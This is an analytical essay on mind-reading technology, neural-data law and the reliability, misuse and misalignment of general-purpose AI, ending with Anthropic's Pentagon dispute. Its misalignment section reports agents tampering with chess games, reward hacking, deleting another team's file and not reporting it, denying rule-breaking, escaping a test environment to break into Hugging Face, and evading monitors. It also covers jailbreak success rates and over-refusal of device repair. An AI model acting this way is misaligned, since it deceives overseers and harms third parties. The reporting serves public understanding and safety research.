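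In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) let 33 volunteers choose whether to lie. Each volunteer saw two ways of splitting money with a stranger who couldn't see the amounts, then sent a message claiming that one of them would earn the stranger more. Volunteers could gain by lying. The researchers averaged each person's brain scans into one image for lies and one for truths, and their software told the two apart 78.8% of the time. On single decisions, it did little better than chance.

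They then ran a second game with the same payoffs, but its messages, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", couldn't be false. The software detected selfish choices in this game about as well as it had detected lies in the first, so it had mostly learned to recognise selfishness or something that goes with it. When the researchers retrained it to ignore whatever the two games had in common, it could still pick out deception, so the brain may contain a signal specific to lying. This is a scientific advance, but the method is still far from a test that could clear or convict anyone.

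People can also deliberately make these tests less accurate. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), fMRI identified every volunteer who was concealing something, but only 33% of them once they had learned countermeasures. *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Begliomini and Dall'Acqua, 2019) found that purely mental countermeasures weakened tests based on particular brain regions. Whole-brain analysis was less affected, but it was not very accurate even without countermeasures.

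The most robust results come from tests of recognition rather than lying. When people see something that matters to them, their brain waves show a bump called the P300 about 300 milliseconds later. An investigator can show a suspect several knives and see whether the murder weapon produces a larger P300. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes a version that caught more than 90% of untrained "guilty" volunteers and more than 80% of those trained to beat it. *The effect of mental countermeasures* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a test that gave volunteers feedback on how well they were hiding what they knew. One brain response to that feedback still had an accuracy index of 0.86 when volunteers used countermeasures. Such tests work only when the investigator knows a detail that an innocent person wouldn't, and they can't show how the suspect came to know it.

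### Reading words from the brain

Neural decoding tries to recover the content of a thought rather than detect whether someone is lying. What a decoder can recover depends on how the brain activity is recorded. fMRI shows where brain activity occurs but lags it by seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields and tracks activity millisecond by millisecond, but it usually needs a large machine in a shielded room. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses cheap electrodes on the scalp and gives a much blurrier signal. Implanted electrodes give the clearest signal but require surgery.

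The words a brain decoder produces can also mean different things. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes decoders that pick from a list of candidates, transcribe exact words or reconstruct the meaning. It also separates attempted, imagined and heard speech. A decoder that works on one kind of speech may fail on another.

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that recovers the meaning of language from brain scans. A volunteer first spends many hours in an fMRI scanner listening to podcasts. A model learns from these scans to predict how that person's brain will respond to any words. To decode a new scan, a language model proposes word sequences, the first model predicts the brain activity each would cause, and the software keeps the sequences whose predictions best match the scan.

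According to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), a brain activity decoder produced text that closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. When a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." It also worked, imperfectly, when volunteers silently imagined telling a story.

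In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Meta's decoder to reconstruct text from the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average with MEG recordings and 67% with EEG. Its mistakes suggested that it relied heavily on the brain's control of the fingers, and so was largely decoding movements rather than thoughts.

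Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, then recorded nine people for ten hours each. The new version got 61% of words right, and for the best volunteer it decoded half the sentences with at most one wrong word. Earlier methods without surgery got 8% of words right, according to Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026). The new version improved steadily each time the amount of data multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. It still needs a room-sized scanner, and it learns from typing, which the paralysed people it is meant for cannot do, as The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) notes. The scanner may get smaller. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the team is looking at portable sensors,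 and that half the present number would work almost as well.

Brain implants come closest to reading private thoughts. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people whose speech was impaired by paralysis and who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speaking. When two of them imagined saying sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary, the software got 26% to 54% of the words wrong.

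The researchers then looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. They had two participants count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words, and the decoder picked up numbers that rose as the counting went on. When participants thought freely about things like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

### How much depends on cooperation?

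| Decoder | What it recovers | What it needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, fMRI (2023) | The gist of a story heard or imagined | Many hours of their own scans, and no resistance |
| Texas, fMRI, moved between people (2024) | The gist of a story heard, less accurately | About an hour of scans, which can be of silent films |
| Meta, MEG (2025 and 2026) | Typed sentences | Active typing, for ten hours in the later version |
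| Implants (2025) | Imagined sentences | Surgery and up to an hour of training on inner speech |

The Texas decoder produced nonsense for people it hadn't been trained on, and for volunteers it had been trained on when they resisted by thinking about something else. Both findings are reassuring, but they describe the weaknesses of one decoder, and later decoders might work against someone's will. A ban on using them that way would still apply.

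The first of these protections has already weakened. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained decoders on two people and transferred them to a third. The third person only had to watch 70 minutes of silent films in the scanner, so that software could align their brain responses with the others'. The transferred decoders performed a little over half as far above chance as a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data. The third person still had to cooperate, but someone who agrees to watch films may not realise that this allows language to be decoded from their brain responses.

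Other decoders also need less from each person than they once did. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, needed as few as 30 practice sentences to decode attempted finger movements from an implant. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) describes software that reconstructs a picture about ten seconds after a volunteer sees it, as early as their second visit. None of this work involves unwilling people, who could defeat a scanner by moving their heads. But *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, points out that a method that needs less data from someone also depends less on their agreement.

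Safeguards built into the device can keep a patient from accidentally broadcasting a thought. Kunz and colleagues trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence, and set another to start only after the user thought a password. The second decoder was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether the user had thought the password. Neither safeguard would protect anyone from an operator who switched it off.

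*Seeing Without Seeing* also identifies a harm from decoder errors. A man misidentified by a camera can show that he was elsewhere, but he has no outside record to contradict a decoder that wrongly reports what he imagined. Greater accuracy would make such errors rarer, but it would also make his denials harder to believe, even when they were true.

### Cognitive liberty

Some lawyers and ethicists want a right that doesn't depend on how well the machines work. Wrye Sententia, an early advocate, defined cognitive liberty in 2004 as a right to think independently and to control one's brain chemistry. She was concerned as much with forced medication and drug laws as with surveillance. In 2017 the bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity (protection from harmful interference with the brain) and psychological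 continuity (protection from personality changes one hasn't agreed to). Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argued in her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain* for cognitive liberty as a broad right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences.

Mental privacy is nearly a pure use objection. A decoder that guesses wrongly reveals nothing, so the right matters more as decoders improve.

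American law already offers some protection against lie detection and mind reading through the privilege against self-incrimination, which stops the government from making people testify against themselves in criminal cases. But the privilege covers testimony, not physical evidence. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court let police take a driver's blood without his consent. It also remarked that a lie detector test may be a way of getting testimony, even though it measures the body. A brain scan could count as physical evidence, because it measures blood flow, or as testimony, because it can reveal a person's answer to a question.

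Farahany argued in 2012 that this division was too crude for neuroscience. She proposed four kinds of evidence: identifying features such as a blood type, automatic reactions, stored records such as memories, and responses, whether silent or spoken. The last kind has the strongest claim to protection, and the privilege may do little for someone whose memories an investigator can read without asking questions. It also doesn't apply to an employer who wants to know who leaked a document, as long as nobody uses the answer in a prosecution. None of this depends on how accurate the technology is, which is an advantage of the privilege over an evidence rule like the one in Scheffer's case.

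Critics of the new rights think existing ones are enough. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz has warned against adding rights for each new technology when human rights treaties already protect freedom of thought absolutely. Rulings by the European Court of Human Rights give this view some support, since the court has applied a right to private life written in 1950 to stored DNA and to face recognition on the Moscow underground. Farahany partly agrees, because she would establish cognitive liberty mainly by interpreting existing rights more broadly. But courts have decided very few cases about freedom of thought, since until recently nobody could access thoughts directly, so it is hard to know what absolute protection would cover.

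Others say that the proposals are too vague. People infer each other's thoughts all the time, and a manager who notices that an employee looks bored has not violated her rights. Many devices also have to read mental states to work. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) notes that an interface for a paralysed person must detect what movement they intend, so the law can't forbid decoding outright. It recommends limiting devices to the information their task requires. This rule is more workable than a general right not to have one's mind read, but it protects people only when the device's task is legitimate. It would not restrict a lie detector, because intruding on someone's thoughts is its task.

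### Neural data in the law

Chile was the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to especially protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a brain-wave headset from Emotiv, an American company. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them without a paid licence. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the product, although nobody had claimed that the headset misread him. But the judges relied partly on ordinary rules about consent to research, so the case is also some evidence that existing rights are enough.

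American states that regulate brain recordings have mostly done so by adding them to their privacy laws. Colorado and California did this in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. These laws apply to companies rather than police, and their definitions have gaps. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, which leaves out most mind reading. California's leaves out anything inferred from nonneural data. If a headset and a camera both reveal that a customer is anxious, only the headset's recording counts as neural data.

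In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, adopted the broader *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It covers other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states, and it warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It is not binding, so its effect will depend on whether countries write similar laws.

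### The EU's ban on emotion recognition

The strictest binding rule on machines that infer what people feel is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The same article restricts live face recognition by police. The emotion rule applies to systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, including software that measures a call centre worker's enthusiasm from her voice.

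Recital 44 objects to both the reliability and the use of emotion recognition systems. It says the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that the systems are unreliable and don't generalise well. Its objection to their use is that employers and schools hold power over the people they would be monitoring, and that the monitoring is intrusive.

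An accurate detector would remove the objection about error and strengthen the one about misuse. Today a worker whom the software calls resentful can say that it is wrong, and she will often be right. If it were accurate, her employer would know that she resented him, and she could no longer hide it by looking cheerful. The ban on using such software at work would still apply, as would Article 5's ban on live face recognition.

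The EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools could still weaken if the technology became accurate. The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider each year whether its list of banned practices needs changing, and a company with a working detector could fairly argue that half the stated case for the ban no longer applied. The safety exemption would also become more tempting to use. An unreliable detector is hard to justify as a safety measure, but an accurate one might spot an exhausted surgeon or a suicidal pupil, and some of the employers and schools asking for it would be sincere. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets the exemption narrowly and does not let employers monitor stress or burnout in general. That interpretation would be much harder to maintain once such monitoring was shown to save lives.

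The ban does not cover police and immigration officers. When they use AI as "polygraphs or similar tools", the Act classes it as high-risk, as it does police searches of stored faces, and an accurate detector would probably meet the accuracy rule for such systems. A border officer could then lawfully use a machine to judge whether an asylum seeker was lying, even though a company could be forbidden to use one to judge whether its receptionist was happy. The recital's argument about power ought to apply more strongly to the border officer than to the company, because the asylum seeker is in a far weaker position than the receptionist.

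## Do general-purpose AI models follow the same path from error to misuse?

Face recognition, DNA tests and lie detectors are each used to answer one kind of question. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, summarise contracts and work for hours on whatever task someone sets them. These models have become far more capable, and fears of deliberate misuse have grown, as the history of face recognition would suggest. But the models still often make ordinary mistakes, and they sometimes do things that neither their users nor their developers wanted, a problem face recognition software doesn't have.

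### Far more capable, still unreliable

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning experiments, and marks the results as it would an employee's. In October 2026 the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as a failure because a person would have had to correct every piece of work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task.

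Some of the mistakes would be easy to miss. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of whether agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can invent a machine learning technique as good as one researchers had just published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, and the article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

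Results on paid work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent matched that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 15.8% in July 2026, still falling short on about five projects in six.

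So the reliability objection holds for a lot of office work today, but perhaps not for long. Epoch has already dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

### Why one error rate cannot describe a model

A laboratory can count a face recognition system's mistakes, but a general-purpose model's error rate depends on what people ask it to do. If each kind of task makes up a share *w* of its use and the model fails at that kind at a rate *e*, the overall rate is

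*E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …*

Suppose a model fails at 2% of bookkeeping tasks and 40% of research tasks. An accountant who gives it one research task for every 19 bookkeeping tasks will see it fail about 4% of the time. Someone who splits their requests evenly between the two will see the same model fail 21% of the time.

Real models are uneven in this way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up and found them mainly in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, which lets developers train models using the results, so models may not have improved as quickly at other kinds of work.

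Test scores can overstate an agent's ability. NIST has looked for agents that solved test problems using information they were not supposed to have. A benchmark counts such an answer as a success, although the same agent might fail at the same problem in ordinary work.

People also differ in how much error they can tolerate. A hospital has no use for a tool that is right one time in ten, but someone who can see at once whether an attempt worked, and who loses little when it fails, can keep trying. As with false matches against a long list, small chances add up over many tries. If each try has a one in ten chance of success, 20 independent tries give an 88% chance that at least one works. Real tries are not independent, since a model that lacks a skill altogether will fail every time, so the true figure is lower. Even so, repeated tries can make a model useful to a criminal before it is dependable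 enough for an honest employer. Computer intruders often find out quickly whether something worked, but someone trying to make a biological weapon usually can't, so a model's mistakes probably protect the public better there.

With face recognition, errors fell and the argument then moved towards use. With general-purpose models, people have to worry about both at once.

### How the inability argument lapsed

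An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes it as one of several ways a developer could justify releasing a model. Others include arguing that outside controls would contain the model or that its behaviour is trustworthy. Inability is the simplest to defend because it assumes nothing about the user, who could even be a terrorist.

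Like the reliability objection to face recognition, the argument fails once the technology improves. Campaigners said police should not use the software because it worked badly, and AI developers said a model was safe to use because it was not good enough to be dangerous.

Developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that say which precautions a model needs, treat a model's inability to do dangerous things as a reason to require fewer precautions. Each framework sets thresholds of dangerous ability. Ordinary precautions are enough for a model that tests below a threshold, but the company must add stricter ones if the model reaches it.

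In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to a model for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned help that would let someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help, but said it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted once they could no longer show that their models lacked these capabilities. This is sensible, because waiting for proof that a model has them could mean waiting for an attack.

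The 2026 evidence on computer attacks is much more direct. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether models could find a way in by themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

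The disputed thresholds have also moved up. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, covers tests for both the High level and the more severe Critical level in biology. For hacking it covers only tests for Critical, apparently because the company no longer doubts that its models are High. For AI that improves AI, OpenAI still tests for High, so it could argue that a model falls below that level. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the evaluation group METR, that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The argument may therefore not last, since a company can't show that a model lacks an ability it can't measure.

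A developer can also try to keep a model incapable of dangerous tasks by leaving dangerous material out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. Removing material on cyberattacks cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because breaking into software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it. Leaving material out may work better where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, but it can't make a model that programs very well incapable of hacking.

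### Refusals, monitoring and restricted access

Once a model can do the dangerous thing, its developer has to stop people from getting it to.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and often runs a second program that blocks them | A cleverly worded request gets through, or an innocent one doesn't |
| Monitoring | Looks for harmful patterns of use and suspends accounts | Staff notice too late, or cannot see what the user does elsewhere |
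| Restricted access | Gives the strongest version only to approved organisations | An approved user misuses it, or a rival releases something similar |

Refusals have the same kinds of errors that people argued about with face recognition. A program that blocks dangerous requests makes false negatives and false positives, and the developer sets the threshold between them. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards succeed. For biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would give an even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. A developer that monitors its users could suspend the account long before then, and a user who did get an answer would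 still be far from having a weapon.

A filter meant to stop misuse can block far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose ten million people use a model and 100 of them intend serious harm. A filter that stops 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly stops 0.5% of the others will block 95 dangerous people and about 50,000 innocent ones. In *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices*, Linford (2026), who writes a daily AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents began refusing to help people reverse-engineer devices they own. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such errors are inherent because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model cannot see. For example, the same email can be used for marketing or for fraud. More capable models may judge context better, but they still can't verify who is using them.

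Restricted access deals with this by finding out who the user is. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers in November and kept Mythos, a twin without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, part of what some lawyers call de facto licensing. But vetting has failed before. The Evansville officer who searched Clearview for personal reasons was an approved user of a restricted tool. His department caught him because it kept records of his searches, so restricted access works much better with monitoring.

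### Misalignment

An ordinary error occurs when a system pursues the right goal but fails to achieve it, and misuse occurs when a person uses a system for a bad goal. Misalignment differs from both because the system competently does something nobody asked for.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research that shows the difference. The researchers told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them to beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%. "Nothing malfunctioned," Ward writes. A more accurate o3 would only have tampered more reliably.

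Training can teach this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's repeated attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the grader usually runs some tests on the code. A model can pass by writing a program that works, or by writing one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. If the grader gives both programs high scores, training reinforces both approaches.

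Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 30% of the time, and the grader catches 60% of attempts to cheat. Cheating then earns the reward 40% of the time, so training favours it over honest work. If the grader caught 80% of attempts, cheating would earn the reward only 20% of the time, and training would favour honest work. Training would still reward the cheats the grader missed, though, so cheating could become both rarer and harder to notice.

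Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat by running 20 models through 25 ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
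| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). With only 25 tasks, small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating, but some have not done so.

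AISI looked for cheating in a harder setting, a set of hacking exercises with explicit rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models broke the rules and most would not admit it when asked. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat, and it considers its figures lower bounds because the detection program may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway.

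Some of this may be literal obedience rather than a hidden aim. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% of agents cheated at the start when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A person could read that instruction as permission. But the cheating spread in ways the instruction doesn't explain. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, against 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. With police cameras, by contrast, one false match does not make the next camera more likely to produce another.

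Cheating has already harmed outsiders. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. InternetUA also reports that an Anthropic study from August found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

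It is less clear whether misalignment grows with capability. The most capable models in Gray Swan's tests are among those that cheat least, perhaps because a model that can do the task honestly has less to gain from cheating. But the tests count only the cheating they detect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its 0.8% cheating rate may therefore be somewhat too low.

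Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the damage could grow. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and cause more harm when they succeed. As with face recognition, total harm also depends on volume, not only on the error rate. At a 1% cheating rate, agents doing a hundred tasks a day would cheat once a day, while agents doing a million would cheat 10,000 times. Some of those agents may have access to bank accounts or power stations.

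### Where the comparison with face recognition breaks down

Face recognition has a few main uses, so legislators can list the ones they want to forbid, as the European Union did with live cameras. But nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. A ban on models that can find security flaws would also take those models away from the people who repair the flaws.

The two technologies also differ in who uses them. Police forces do most of the face recognition that worries its critics, and they answer to courts, ministers and inspectors. General-purpose AI has more than a billion users. Rules that depend on an institution's good behaviour, like the Metropolitan Police's policy on watchlists, don't work when the user is an anonymous customer. The developer is the nearest equivalent to such an institution, so preventing misuse depends heavily on its safeguards.

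Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it can no longer control how people use the model. Anyone can run it on their own computers, remove its refusals and use it unmonitored. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the leading closed models had been six or seven months earlier. In a later issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model hacked six versions of the Firefox browser unaided, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Restricting access to the strongest model therefore delays wide access to similar capabilities by months rather than years. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the restricted model finds.

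Face matching software can also be copied, but it is of little use without a collection of named faces, so lawmakers can regulate the collection as well as the software. Rules on whose records the police may search have restrained both face recognition and DNA testing. A language model contains most of what it needs, so there is no separate database to limit.

Finally, face recognition software suggests a match, and a person decides whether to arrest anyone. Officers sometimes check matches badly, as those who jailed Kimberlee Williams did, but they have a chance to catch the mistake. Agents act by themselves, and the one that deleted another team's file did so before anyone had checked. Reliability therefore still matters a great deal when no human checks before the system acts, which is why Anthropic cited it when it refused to support fully autonomous weapons.

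### Are accidents and misalignment the main danger?

Some people think the comparison with face recognition draws attention to the wrong risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that present methods cannot give a superintelligent AI the aims its makers want, so it would pursue different aims and kill everyone in the process. If they are right, the builder's intentions would hardly matter, and rules against misuse would not address the danger.

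One can accept much less than this and still prioritize misalignment. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, and few people want to cause a catastrophe. A misaligned model could act against the wishes of all its users, including the careful ones. Safeguards against misuse don't address this problem. Refusals block harmful requests and vetting screens out customers likely to misuse a model, but a company's own staff use its strongest models before anyone else does.

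Recorded incidents give this view some support. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents of lost control. It also reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that rushed repairs of flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. Those outages were accidents, in which people hurrying to fix real flaws broke something else.

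Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They argued that companies would not give important work to a system that took its instructions too literally, because it would have failed at less important work first. Organisations ought to behave this way, but Gray Swan's results make it harder to believe that they do, since a model that cheated in most of its runs was already on sale.

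Misuse may be the harder problem for now, because human attackers adapt to defences and hide on purpose, while today's misaligned agents are fairly easy to catch. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived people. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also judges that the agents could not have kept a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. But this reassurance depends on what agents cannot yet do, and it will no longer hold if they learn to evade monitors. AISI reported in December 2026 that the newest models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

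Which danger is greater probably depends on the model. For open-weight models, misuse seems more pressing, because anyone can get a copy and nobody can withdraw it. For the strongest models, which a few companies control closely, misalignment deserves more concern, because restricting access doesn't change how the model itself behaves.

Progress on misalignment could also make misuse worse. An agent that cheats is hard to misuse reliably, because it may falsely report success or draw attention to its user. Training that made agents do exactly what their operators intended would remove that obstacle. The developer would then have to decide whose intentions the agent should follow and when it should refuse.

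## What did Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show about limits based on reliability?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The company defended the limit on surveillance mainly on principle, and the limit on weapons mainly because AI was not yet reliable enough.

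US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers had always excluded both uses. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the restrictions on these two uses. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

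### Two limits and their reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

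One reader commented online that this pairing was odd because one limit was moral and the other was only a judgement that it was too early. The reader worried that some of Anthropic's supporters hadn't noticed the difference.

The difference is real, but each limit rested partly on reliability and partly on other concerns. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". A more accurate model would not provide them, because people would still have to decide who may launch the weapon, who can stop it and who is responsible for a wrongful killing. In emails to the Pentagon, he also objected to surveillance on technical grounds, writing that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

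| Reason | Limit it supports | Would it survive a model that made no mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values | Surveillance | Yes |
| Claude might collect more than the user intended | Surveillance | No |
| Today's systems are not reliable enough | Weapons | No |
| Oversight and guardrails are missing | Weapons | Yes, until someone provides them |

The objection about guardrails can therefore stop applying too, like the objection to police discretion that succeeded in *Bridges* but failed six years later, after the police had written better rules.

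A supplier has good reason to talk about its product's failures, because it knows them better than the customer does, while it has no special authority on what democracy requires. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess the military. But that kind of argument no longer applies once the failures are fixed. He also didn't say how reliable a weapon would have to be, so the company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, is left to decide when its limit ends.

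For now the claim about reliability is hard to dispute, since even Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, sometimes cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

### How AI turns purchased records into surveillance

Amodei begins his argument about surveillance with records that the government can already buy. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have taken the view that the ruling doesn't cover the records of people's movements, web browsing and associations that brokers sell on the open market.

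A single location record shows only that one phone was in one place at one time. But thousands of them show where the phone is at night, and property records give the name of the person who lives there. The phone's location on other days shows which church she attends, which doctor she sees and which political meetings she goes to. Phones near hers show who went with her, and browsing records show what she reads.

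Until recently, the work needed to assemble such a file protected most people. If one file takes an analyst ten hours, files on 260 million American adults would take 2.6 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.3 million analysts. If an AI system could do it for a dollar a file, files on all of them would cost $260 million, not much more than the ceiling on Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei warned that AI could do this "automatically and at massive scale".

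Mistakes would matter when combining purchased records, since a system might merge those of two people with the same name. But a system that never did so would be a greater threat to privacy. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow combining the records, because each purchase is lawful and no law clearly forbids putting them together.

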